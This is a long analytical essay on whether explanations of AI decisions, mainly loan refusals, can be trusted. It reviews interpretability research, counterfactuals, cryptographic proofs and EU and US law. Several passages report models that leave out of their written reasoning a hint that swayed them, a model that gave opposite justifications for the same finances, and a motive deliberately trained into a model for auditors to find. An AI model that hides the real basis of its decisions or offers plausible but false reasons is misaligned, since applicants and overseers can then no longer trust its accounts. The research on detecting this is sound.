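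Other researchers plant a hint, such as a user's suggested answer, in a test question. If the model changes its answer to match the hint, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the test on 12 models with downloadable weights and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. How the developer had trained the model predicted the rate better than the model's size did.

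The newer figures look better, but they depend on the method of counting. Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, and the overall rates differed by as much as 12.9 percentage points. In a keyword search, Young also found that the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their working notes but only 28.6% of their final answers. A bank that sent customers only the final answer would therefore withhold many of these acknowledgements, even if it meant no harm.

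Written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model can't do the task without it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence for this, and evidence that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. An agent planning a break-in over several hours probably needs its notes, which gives some reason to trust the transcripts that METR's investigators read after the attack on Hugging Face. A language model can judge a one-page loan application with little or no written reasoning, so a bank has less reason to trust what it writes. Even necessary reasoning can be incomplete, as Arcuschin and colleagues point out, because a model may work through an applicant's debts in writing and still be influenced by her name without mentioning it.

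### Looking inside

Researchers can also study the numbers the model computes instead of what it writes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, by building a more readable substitute with 30 million components, many of which correspond to recognisable ideas. When the model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", they traced a step from Dallas to Texas and another from Texas to Austin. They confirmed this by replacing the internal representation of Texas with that of California, and the model then answered "Sacramento".

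The explanation is convincing because the researchers used it to predict what an intervention would do. But they got satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. A bank that could only partly explain a quarter of its refusals would not satisfy many customers.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a newer technique. Researchers train one copy of a model to turn the model's internal numbers into a sentence, and a second copy to recover the numbers from the sentence alone. The closer the recovered numbers are to the originals, the better the sentence scores. In a test, auditors had to find a motive that Anthropic had deliberately trained into a model. They succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the technique and less than 3% without it.

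Anthropic warns that the sentences can be wrong and sometimes include details that the original text didn't contain. A good score doesn't rule this out. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that a version whose training started from implausible sentences recovered the numbers nearly as well as the normal one, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether such tools help explain ordinary behaviour. In one case, Google's model Gemma 3 misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 attempts to describe a short piece of computer code. When the researchers renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30, showing that the names had caused most of the errors. The researchers collected many such experiments and asked another AI model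 to predict which changes to a prompt would alter the behaviour. Giving the predictor any of three tools for reading internal numbers, including the one from Anthropic, didn't improve its predictions.

The tools usually picked up both the cause and the behaviour but not the connection between them. Anthropic's tool stated the connection outright for only 0.6% of the changes that mattered. Researchers had found such tools helpful with motives planted through training, which tend to stand out because they appear nowhere in the prompt, whereas the cause of an ordinary mistake is one of many things already there. Karvonen and colleagues concede that their test covers only behaviour that a change of wording can explain. The tools may be more useful where no such experiment is possible, such as finding out whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested.

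A bank could do this experiment on a refused loan by running the application again without the sentence about religion, or with a different name, and seeing whether the answer changes. This tests the decision itself, so the bank doesn't have to trust the model's account of it. Karvonen and colleagues ran similar experiments and spent roughly $1 to $2 on each full investigation, most of it on a strong model that chose and ran the experiments. But the bank can test only the factors it thinks of, and Arcuschin and colleagues' software has the same limit.

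### Models that people can read

In 2019 Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued that organisations making high-stakes decisions should stop explaining models that nobody can read and use readable ones instead, such as a short list of rules or a points table. A post-hoc explanation can't match the model perfectly, because if it did, a bank could use the explanation and discard the model. If the explanation is a simpler formula that agrees with the model 90% of the time, then in one case in ten the bank would be giving reasons from a formula that would have decided differently.

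Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are less accurate on data in tables with meaningful columns, such as income or length of employment. Rudin's best-known example is a short list of rules that predicts whether someone will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. The rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use, which can draw on more than 100 pieces of information. The list isn't necessarily fair, since it treats young men more harshly than young women, but anyone can see this and object.

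New and Castro would answer that some complex models are better, as Deep Patient was at predicting disease. Rudin's claim is weakest for images and free text. No short list of rules can read a customer's bank statements the way a language model can. A bank could still use the language model only to extract the figures, which staff can check against the documents, and let a readable model make the decision.

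Another reply is that few customers can understand a "readable" model. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, notes that even the simplest machine-learning methods require some mathematics. Logistic regression, a standard choice for credit scores, is a formula whose coefficients mean little to most borrowers. Companies also object because competitors can easily copy a short rule.

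For an ordinary loan application, Rudin's argument holds up fairly well against these replies. The data are in a table, and most of the problems with SHAP and counterfactuals disappear if the model is additive or a small tree. Górski cites research in which banks already tended to choose simpler models that were accurate enough, though mainly so that their own staff could understand and improve them. Rudin would bar an unreadable model from high-stakes decisions wherever a readable one performs as well. Under that rule, a lender would have to try a simple model first, while a hospital could keep Deep Patient if no readable model performed as well.

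### Reasons instead of mechanics

Górski doubts that even an accurate description of the model gives refused customers what they need. People expect a judge to explain a ruling with the relevant facts, the rules that apply to them, and an argument leading from one to the other, not with a description of brain activity. A Polish judge who relies on an expert witness can't simply write that the expert has decided the case, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should meet the same standard. He would therefore read the European right to explanation as a right to a justification.

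Such a letter might tell the customer that her repayments would take up 45% of her income, that the bank's lending policy limits them to 40% because borrowers above that level often fall behind, and that she can send evidence of other income. She can dispute each part. She may have earnings that the bank missed, or the limit may be unreasonable for someone who pays no rent. A list of SHAP values would give her much less to dispute. Fowler made a similar demand for reasons that don't depend on a computer's advice.

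A justification can be sensible and still have nothing to do with the decision. Claude Sonnet 4 gave sensible financial reasons both for approving and for rejecting applications with the same finances. Górski suggests that language models could draft justifications, with expert rules to constrain them, but a fluent draft could make it harder to notice when the reasons are unrelated to the decision.

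An honest bank would therefore test a justification before sending it. It could lower the repayments to 39% of income, run the application again and see whether the model approves it. It could also look for similar customers who got loans at 45%. If it finds many, the ratio doesn't explain why the bank refused her, even though it may be a good reason to refuse someone.

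## Can the person affected tell whether an explanation is true?

A bank can test the reason for its decision before sending it to an applicant, but the applicant only gets the letter. Two French computer scientists have proved that she can't tell from a single letter whether the stated reason was the real one.

### The bouncer at the door

*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares a remote AI service to a nightclub bouncer. The bouncer turns people away because of their skin colour, which is illegal, so he gives another reason. He tells a guest in white shoes that the club doesn't allow white shoes. She sees that her shoes are white and goes home.

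The assumptions favour the guest. The bouncer always gives a reason, and it always applies to her, matches his decision and amounts to a strict rule, such as that nobody in white shoes gets in. She would notice if he mentioned skin colour. But she can't read his mind, just as a loan applicant can't look inside the bank's model. If a false reason can go undetected under these conditions, it can do so more easily when reasons are vague or incomplete.

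Suppose a bank may lawfully consider only whether a loan is long or short and whether the applicant has savings. That makes four kinds of applicant. The bank can approve or refuse each kind, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible lawful rules. It refuses Anna and tells her that it doesn't lend for more than 36 months. She would normally never hear about the other three people in the table.

| Applicant | Loan term | Savings | Sex | Result | Lawful rules that fit all results so far |
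|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 48 months | None | Woman | Refused | 8 |
| Ben | 24 months | None | Man | Approved | 4 |
| Carl | 48 months | $5,000 | Man | Approved | 2 |
| David | 48 months | None | Man | Approved | 0 |

Half of the possible lawful rules would refuse Anna, including the one the bank gave her, so her letter is no evidence that her sex mattered. The share is always one half, however many lawful features there are, because every rule that refuses her has an opposite that approves her. Ben's loan also fits the bank's reason, but Carl's 48-month loan doesn't. The bank may only have left something out of its explanation, because a rule against long loans for people without savings fits all three results. But David matches Anna in everything the bank is allowed to consider, so no lawful rule can explain why he got a loan and she didn't.

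Le Merrer and Trédan call two such applicants an incoherent pair. They prove that a model produces at least one incoherent pair if and only if it uses a forbidden feature. In principle, anyone could check for this by trying every possible applicant, but with 20 inputs that can each take ten values, there are 10²⁰ applicants to try.

The proof means that a true reason and a false one can look the same to the person who receives them, though not that banks lie. This also hurts honest banks, because the recipient has no more reason to believe their letters than a dishonest bank's. Using a standard explanation method doesn't help, since researchers have shown that a company can manipulate the usual methods to make an unfair model look fair. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a survey of over 300 publications, concludes that explanations computed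 after the decision cannot certify that a model is fair.

### Why Facebook showed you that advert

Advertising is a good place to test explanations, because a researcher can buy an advert and so know who was meant to see it. Since 2014 Facebook has had a button that tells users why they are seeing a particular advert. *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues, 2018) compared its explanations with the truth. The researchers wrote a browser extension that recorded adverts and explanations, and 35 colleagues and relatives installed it. It collected 26,173 adverts. The researchers also ran 135 campaigns aimed at these people, and 96 reached at least one of them.

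In 79 campaigns the researchers combined two or three targeting criteria, but Facebook never showed users more than one. If two criteria were of the same type, it showed the more common one. When the researchers targeted a user for liking both video games and photography, Facebook mentioned only video games, an interest she shared with 915 million people. In 26 campaigns they targeted people on a contact list who also had a certain interest. Facebook mentioned the interest and left out the list. When an advertiser used information from a data broker, such as a person's income level, Facebook named the broker but not the information.

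Facebook also suggested criteria that nobody had used. In 65 campaigns the researchers set no location, yet Facebook told users that the advertiser might want to reach people living in or near their city. Andreou and colleagues call this misleading rather than false because Facebook said "might", and they didn't think it had done this on purpose. A member of the team pointed out in The Conversation that Facebook never claimed its explanations were complete. It typically wrote "one reason you're seeing this ad is" and added that there might be others. The researchers also worried that advertisers could hide sensitive targeting behind a harmless criterion. Facebook told Quartz that it aimed to catch such attempts when it reviewed adverts before publication.

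A user could have checked these explanations and found nothing wrong, because she does like video games and live in that city. The volunteers weren't a representative sample, but one counterexample is enough to show that an explanation can be incomplete, and the researchers found dozens.

In 2023 Meta added to its explanations a list of the user's activity that had influenced the choice of advert. Cai, Shenoy and Gupta, engineers at Meta, said in a talk that such explanations are difficult because the models make "nonintuitive connections between user activity and ads", several models work in a chain, and the explanation has to appear within one or two seconds. Advertisers can now specify hardly any criteria and let Meta's AI choose the audience.

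Burgess, Carah and colleagues (2024), in *Why Am I Seeing This Ad*, used data from the Australian Ad Observatory and found that Meta's explanations still didn't always match how the system works. Castleman and Korolova (2024), in *Why am I Still Seeing This*, collected 3,868 adverts from 201 Facebook users in early 2024. Some were for things only local people could use, such as a clinic or an event in one town. For 67% of these, Meta gave only generic reasons, such as that the advertiser wanted to reach adults in the United States. Castleman and Korolova suspect AI targeting is the cause, but Meta doesn't disclose which adverts use it.

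The researchers also tested whether users could change the adverts they saw. They compared participants who told Facebook to show them less about parenting or weight control with others who hadn't, and found no statistically significant difference. The study may have missed a modest effect, though, because it collected at most 22 adverts per person. Among participants assigned to the parenting topic, the share of parenting adverts fell from 16.3% to 13.9% for those who used the control and rose from 13.0% to 19.1% for the rest.

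In 2018 Facebook's explanations left out criteria that an advertiser had chosen. By 2024 an advertiser might choose only "adults in the United States", so an accurate explanation would have to describe why Meta's model picked this particular user.

The EU's Digital Services Act now requires platforms to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems, and *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) argues that this duty covers the systems that choose adverts. The act also bans targeting adverts at people by profiling them on sensitive data such as their health. But according to *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), when Meta's auditors checked this ban, they relied on the fact that whoever controlled the data was contractually responsible for it. A user who suspects she was shown an advert because of her illness could not find out from that whether she was right.

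### Choosing among true explanations

A company can also mislead people without stating anything false. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lender, Bob, who refuses Alice a loan. He truthfully tells her that she would have got it if she had earned €10,000 more and worked for two more years. She gets a raise, reapplies two years later and gets the loan. Bob knew, but didn't tell her, that the model would have accepted her first application if she had been a man.

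Most refusals have many valid counterfactuals, so choosing one isn't wrong in itself. Hinns and colleagues assume that a lender has a procedure for generating candidates and a measure for ranking them, usually by how small the change is. They call an explanation cherry-picked if another candidate ranks higher on the lender's own measure. Bob had said he preferred explanations with fewer changes, but he gave one with two changes even though "be a man" is only one.

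The lender's measure can be hard to determine. In another of their examples, the applicant is a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job who earns €25,000. The table shows three of the changes that would have got her the loan. The last column gives a standard measure of distance that accounts for the size of each change.

| What would have had to differ | Number of changes | Distance |
|---|---|---|
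| Earn €28,000 and be a man | 2 | 1.04 |
| Earn €26,000, have a permanent job and be 31 | 3 | 1.02 |
| Earn €30,000, have a permanent job and be 35 | 3 | 1.50 |

The first row is best by number of changes and the second by distance. Both measures are reasonable, so a lender that names its measure only after seeing the candidates can choose the one that favours the answer it wants to give.

A lender may also mean well by leaving out sex. A customer can't act on the advice to be a man, so the lender might show only changes she can make. But if she wants to contest the refusal, she needs the evidence that being a man would have got her the loan. The lender could avoid this conflict by giving her the practical advice and separately telling her whether changing any protected characteristic would have changed the result.

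Hinns and colleagues used American income data to test how well an auditor could detect cherry-picked explanations. The imaginary provider avoided any explanation that changed a person's sex, relationship or marital status. At first the auditor had the model, the code and all the settings. When the provider claimed to rank explanations by the number of changes, the auditor found nothing wrong in the first ten cases, because the cherry-picked explanations scored as well as the best ones. Eight of the first 100 cases revealed the cherry-picking. When the provider claimed to rank by distance, which produces fewer ties, ten cases were enough to detect it.

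An auditor who doesn't know the random settings does worse. The method searches for counterfactuals partly at random, and its results varied enough to hide the cherry-picking in some cases. In 25 of 100 comparisons, the explanations that avoided sensitive characteristics needed fewer changes on average than the unrestricted ones, so an auditor looking for suspiciously poor explanations would have missed them.

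An applicant has even less evidence, since she sees only the explanation. Hinns and colleagues consider it infeasible for applicants to detect a false explanation in almost all realistic settings, even if several of them compare letters. They might succeed if the lender claims to use a very simple model and the letters together show a pattern that no such model could produce.

Even with full access, an auditor who reruns the procedure and gets the same explanation has shown only that the lender could have produced it that way. The lender may have tried other settings and discarded the results. Hinns and colleagues want to limit the lender's choices in advance. In banking, for example, shared standards could fix the measure and the method, and a rule could determine the random settings. That seems more promising than catching cherry-picking afterwards, but people would have to agree on the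 standards and someone would have to enforce them.

### Reasons with nothing in them

An applicant may not even notice when an explanation contains no information. In a 1978 experiment, the psychologists Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz had someone ask people at a photocopier to let them copy five pages first. When the person gave no reason, 60% agreed. When the person said they were in a rush, 94% agreed. When the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone at a photocopier, 93% agreed.

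When the request was for 20 pages instead of five, the empty reason no longer helped. Only 24% agreed, the same as with no reason, while 42% agreed when the person asking said they were in a rush. People seem to have thought about the reason when the favour would take more of their time.

In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues ran a similar experiment with thirty people using a program that recommended food. Some received real explanations for the recommendations, some received explanations without any content, and some received none. The empty explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones. The study was small, and following a bad food recommendation usually does little harm.

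A refused loan is probably more like the 20 pages, so applicants may read the reason more carefully than these users did. They may still trust the company too much. Castleman and Korolova cite research in which people given incomplete or wrong explanations tried to work out a reason for themselves and were reluctant to blame the algorithm. Careful reading also helps only against empty reasons. "No white shoes" is specific, and the guest can confirm that it applies to her, but she can't tell from reading it whether it is the real reason.

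### Sending in two applicants

Anti-discrimination groups have a better way to test a bouncer than asking for an explanation. They send several people to the door who differ only in the feature the group suspects is the reason for refusal, such as skin colour, and see who gets in. A matched-pair test of a lender also avoids relying on the lender's explanation. The testers submit two applications that are identical except for one trait and compare the results.

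The number of pairs they need depends on how often the trait matters. If a share *p* of pairs get different results, the chance of seeing at least one such pair among *n* is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 5% of pairs get different results, checking 59 pairs gives a 95% chance of finding at least one difference, because the chance that all 59 pairs get matching results is 0.95^59, or just under 5%.

To estimate realistic values of *p*, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on German credit records and treated four characteristics as forbidden. They then replaced the forbidden characteristics in real profiles with those of other people and counted how often the prediction changed. The formula gives the last two columns of the table.

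| Characteristic changed | Pairs with different results | Pairs for a 95% chance | Pairs for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and marital status | 0.27% | 1,109 | 1,704 |
| Age | 1.40% | 213 | 327 |
| Employment | 1.86% | 160 | 246 |
| Being a foreigner | 2.27% | 131 | 201 |
| All four at once | 4.25% | 69 | 107 |

Le Merrer and Trédan give higher numbers, from 160 to 2,555 pairs, for 99% confidence, but those numbers correspond to 99.9%. The test is therefore somewhat easier than they suggest, though still far beyond what one applicant could do. The percentages are averages, and they varied a lot between networks.

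Testers who stopped after 59 pairs would have only about a 15% chance of noticing that sex and marital status mattered. At a rate of 0.27%, these characteristics could change the result for 2,700 people if a bank used such a model to decide a million applications. Finding no pair like Anna and David is therefore only weak evidence that a model is fair, even though a single such pair is strong evidence that it isn't.

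Severe discrimination usually shows up much sooner. As a rule of thumb, American regulators treat a selection process as suspect if one group's success rate is less than 80% of another's. Suppose a bank approves 60% of loan applicants when they apply as men and 48% when the same people apply as women, and that everyone approved as a woman would also be approved as a man. Then 12% of pairs get different results, and testers need 24 pairs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such pair. If the approval rates are only 10% and 8%, then 2% of pairs get different results and the testers need 149 pairs for the same chance. In most of those pairs the bank refuses both applications, so the testers see no difference in treatment.

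Matched pairs have other weaknesses. A language model may give different answers to the same application, so testers have to submit each one several times to know whether the trait made the difference. Matched pairs can also miss indirect discrimination. If two applicants differ in ethnicity but have the same address, a model that uses the neighbourhood as a stand-in for race, like the insurer's in Bengio's example, will treat them alike. Testers also have to know which features to match, and there may be many. Andreou and colleagues found one user for whom Facebook listed 893 advertising attributes.

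An applicant can hardly run such a test herself. If she sent her bank 118 invented applications, it would probably suspect fraud, and online services often limit how many requests one person can make. A group can do more, as when researchers used 43 Uber accounts to study how the company raises prices when demand is high. But even a group can't be sure that a company uses the same model for the testers as for everyone else.

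### Proving the calculation without showing the model

In 2019 Le Merrer and Trédan knew of no cryptographic method for verifying explanations, although cryptography could already be used to check that a cloud company had stored a file or done a calculation correctly. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) presents such a method for LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour for cases similar to one customer's. With this method, a bank can prove that it computed an explanation correctly from one fixed model while keeping the model secret.

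The bank publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model, which is a short string of characters calculated from the model's weights. Nobody can work out the weights from the string, and the bank can't later pretend that it had committed to a different model.

The bank then uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In the usual illustration, you have two balls, one red and one green, that look identical to a colour-blind friend. He hides them behind his back, swaps them or not, and shows them again. You tell him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, you would have to guess, and you would be right 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers, he is convinced that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which is red. ExpProof replaces the rounds with a single file that a computer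 can check.

For a loan, the procedure would go like this:

1. The bank publishes a commitment to its model, and commits to a random number. It also fixes the settings for LIME.
2. The customer sends her application with a random number of her own.
3. The bank runs the model and computes the explanation. The two random numbers together determine which altered copies of her application LIME uses, so neither side can pick convenient ones.
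4. The bank sends her the decision, the explanation and a proof that both came from the committed model.
5. Her software checks the proof against the published commitment.

The proof prevents the bank from deciding with one model and explaining with another, swapping models for certain customers, or adjusting LIME's settings after seeing the application. The shared random number also removes the kind of freedom that made cherry-picking so hard to detect in Hinns and colleagues' experiment, although ExpProof doesn't produce counterfactuals. The customer needs only her own letter. Without such a proof, as Yadav and colleagues point out, she would have to collect many decisions and explanations and look for contradictions.

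Creating a proof for standard LIME took at most 1.5 minutes on a server with 64 processors. Checking it took at most 0.12 seconds, and the proof file was no larger than 13 kilobytes, so the bank does nearly all the computing. If each proof took 1.5 minutes, a bank with 10,000 applications a day would need about 11 such servers running day and night, or it could produce proofs only for customers who ask. A more elaborate version of LIME, which looks for the nearest case with the opposite result and explains the model's behaviour there, took almost five minutes per proof.

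The proof guarantees only that the bank calculated correctly. LIME's simple formula may fit the customer's case badly, and then she learns little from the explanation even though it was computed correctly. The bank may also start from wrong facts. In ExpProof the customer supplies the data herself, but a real bank adds a credit agency's file. If that file lists a debt she has already repaid, the proof will still pass.

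The proof also doesn't show that the model is fair. A bank can commit to a model that discriminates and apply it consistently to everyone. Yadav and colleagues also acknowledge that a company could have trained the model to give harmless-looking explanations for biased decisions. Ruling that out would require a proof of how the company trained the model, which other cryptographers are working on.

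It is also unclear how far the method scales. The neural networks in the tests had two layers of 16 units each, with fewer than a thousand weights in total, and the random forests had five or six trees. Customers' data had at most 23 inputs. Many lenders could manage with models not much larger than these. But the bank has to prove what the model predicts for each of about 300 altered applications, and Yadav and colleagues did not try this with a model close to the size of a language model, which has billions of weights.

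Commitments could also make matched-pair tests more useful. Suppose a bank publishes its commitment, and a consumer group then submits 300 pairs and demands a proof with every result. The group would know that all 600 answers came from the committed model. An applicant whose own proof refers to the same commitment would know that the group had tested the model that refused her. She could not learn this from the test or the proof alone. She would still depend on the group to have tested the trait that mattered in her case.

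## What does the law make companies explain, and do they comply?

An applicant who doubts her bank's letter can't inspect the model, but a regulator or a court can order the company to reveal more. How much she can demand depends on where she lives and how much a human took part in the decision. Some legislators now also require frontier developers to report publicly on the dangers of their models. Those requirements are new, so the best evidence on whether legal requirements work comes from a New York City law on hiring software and an EU law on online platforms.

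### The European right to an explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A company may make such a decision if a contract requires it, the person consents or a law allows it. In the first two cases, the person can demand that a human step in, state their own view and contest the result. Articles 13 and 14 entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company obtains their data, and Article 15 entitles them to it whenever they ask. The GDPR mentions an explanation "of the decision reached" only in its preamble.

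In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation would create a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi answered that legislators had left this right out of the binding articles. They pointed out that Articles 13 and 14 require a company to give the information before it makes a decision, so it can only describe the system in general. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information isn't meaningful unless it helps someone use her rights, including the right to contest a decision. On Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi's reading, a bank could write "we consider income and payment history" to everyone, while on Selbst and Powles's it would have to tell a refused customer what had counted against her.

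The word "solely" limits the right further. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) quotes a warning by Wagner and others that a human may "rubber stamp" what an algorithm has prepared, for lack of time, context or skill. A bank could then argue that a person had made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A customer can therefore ask the agency that scored her for an explanation, even though it was the lender that refused her.

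### A phone contract for €10 a month

The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of the dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by the company that is now Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that the information it had not already disclosed was a trade secret.

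In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the company had told CK too little. It had given her a score and stated that certain social and demographic data had received "equal weighting". The ruling became final, but the company told her nothing more, and the City of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling because it thought the company had done enough. CK sued again. The judge in the new case noticed that the score sent to CK showed very good credit, although the assessment used to refuse her had found that she couldn't be relied on to pay €10 a month.

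The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what CK needed. The expert said CK needed the personal data the company had used, the formula, the value it had given her on each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert said she should also get a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the explanation was true.

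On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice held that Article 15 gives people like CK "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated decision worked and of its result. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a form she can understand. A complex formula or a description of every step doesn't meet this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company can't use the complexity of its model as an excuse. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. That is close to a counterfactual explanation, but the Court didn't address which of many possible counterfactuals a company should choose.

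The Court ruled that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court. That body weighs the interests in each case and may release all, part or none of the material, so CK did not automatically get the expert's list. The authority or court could, for example, let CK learn that her address had lowered her score without showing her the formula. The Court also found that an Austrian rule that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake conflicts with the GDPR.

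This is a sensible answer to the problem Le Merrer and Trédan described, since an authority can compare CK's score with other people's even if she can't. But the authority needs staff with the time and skill to make the comparison, and the judges in Vienna needed an expert just to decide what to ask for. CK had held a final judgment in her favour for more than five years by the time the Court of Justice ruled.

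### Did the EU delay its newer right?

Article 86 of the AI Act lets a person ask the deployer of an AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in the act's Annex III, including recruitment, education and credit scoring. The decision must affect the person legally or in a similarly serious way, and she must consider the effect harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that a human made with the help of the system's output, so a job applicant could use it even if a recruiter had looked at the software's ranking before rejecting her.

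The right was due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. Nine days before that date, the EU published the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the rules for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the act's third chapter, but Article 86 is in a later chapter, so its date didn't change. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte warns companies in *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) not to assume that the whole act has been postponed.

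One argument an employer can make for refusing an explanation is that its software won't count as high-risk until December 2027. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes this view, concluding that the right's practical reach depends on when the rules for high-risk systems take effect.

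The second argument could last much longer. Under the amended Article 111, "this Regulation" applies to high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if their design later changes significantly. Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm, describes the exemption in the same broad terms. Read literally, "this Regulation" includes Article 86, so an employer that installed ranking software in November 2027 and never redesigned it would never owe a rejected applicant an explanation under the act. CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), which Microsoft promoted, describes the exemption as relief only from the duties in the third chapter, which would leave Article 86 in force. Courts will have to choose between these readings, and until they do, an employer can plausibly dispute a rejected applicant's right to an explanation. Public authorities must make even their older systems comply by August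 2030.

A provider can also argue that its system isn't high-risk because it only does a narrow preparatory task, such as sorting CVs into a database, though a system that profiles people can't use this exception. According to CMS, the provider still has to register the system, but since the amendment it no longer has to publish its reasons for claiming the exception. That would make it harder for a rejected applicant to see whether the claim was justified.

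Borrowers can also seek an explanation under the new Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, as Regulation Tomorrow's *Published in OJ CCD II* (2023) reported. Article 86 applies only where no other EU law gives the same right, and Górski argues that the directive does so for credit. Mondaq's *Consumer Credit Directive II* explains that when a lender uses automated processing to assess a borrower, the borrower can ask for human intervention, a clear explanation and a review of the decision. The explanation has to cover the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. These rights apply even when the decision is only partly automated, so a bank can't avoid the duty to explain by having an employee approve each refusal.

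### Reasons for a refusal in the United States

American lenders still have to give reasons when they refuse credit, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the rule that implements it, Regulation B. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s *Circular 2023-03* (2023) restates that these reasons must be specific, must be the principal ones, and must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Many lenders use a sample form with a checklist of common reasons, such as length of employment. The CFPB warned lenders using AI that they can't choose the closest reason on the list if it doesn't accurately describe what the model used. If a model rejected an applicant because of her profession, for example, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason.

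Even an accurate notice can contain little information. The official commentary on Regulation B lets a lender name a factor without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant. A lender can write "length of residence", for example, and leave the applicant to guess that hers was too short. That guess is easy, but it is much harder to guess how a factor affected a machine-learned score, because more savings may sometimes count against her.

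The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents on 12 May 2025. According to the law firm WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments*, these included the guidance on credit refusals by AI. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawal isn't necessarily final. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (2026) describes a similar new circular from May 2026, but its number and subject are so close to those of a withdrawn 2022 circular that the article may have confused the two.

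Lenders have to give reasons whichever is true, because the statute and the regulation require it. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists three changes that took effect in July 2026, and none concerns the statement of reasons. One does limit what a borrower can do with that statement. Regulation B no longer treats a lending rule as discriminatory merely because it harms one group more than others. A borrower whose letter named her neighbourhood might once have used it to start such a complaint under the regulation, but she would now need other grounds.

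### California's rules on automated decisions

California's privacy agency has written a broader rule, which businesses must follow from 1 January 2027. It covers significant decisions about finance, housing, education, jobs and healthcare. A business must tell people before it uses automated technology to make such a decision and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. If someone asks, the business must explain why it used the technology, how the technology processed their information to produce the output, and how the business used that output in the decision.

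The duty applies only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. It doesn't apply if someone who understands the output reviews it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. A business may also leave trade secrets out of its explanation, and unlike in Europe, it doesn't have to submit them to an authority first. California's privacy statute exempts personal data that federal financial privacy law already covers, so many people refused loans will have to rely on the federal notice. The rules will probably do more for tenants and job applicants, who had no comparable general right to reasons.

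### Duties on frontier developers

Three newer sets of rules require system disclosures and incident reports from frontier developers. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and legislators then rewrote it to follow California's law closely. Both states put the heaviest duties on developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The third set is the EU's AI Act, and a voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply with it. The European Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, two months late, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

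| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties under the AI Act since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| What the company publishes | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Largely the same | Summaries of its framework and model reports where these help to reduce risk; the full versions go to the EU's AI Office |
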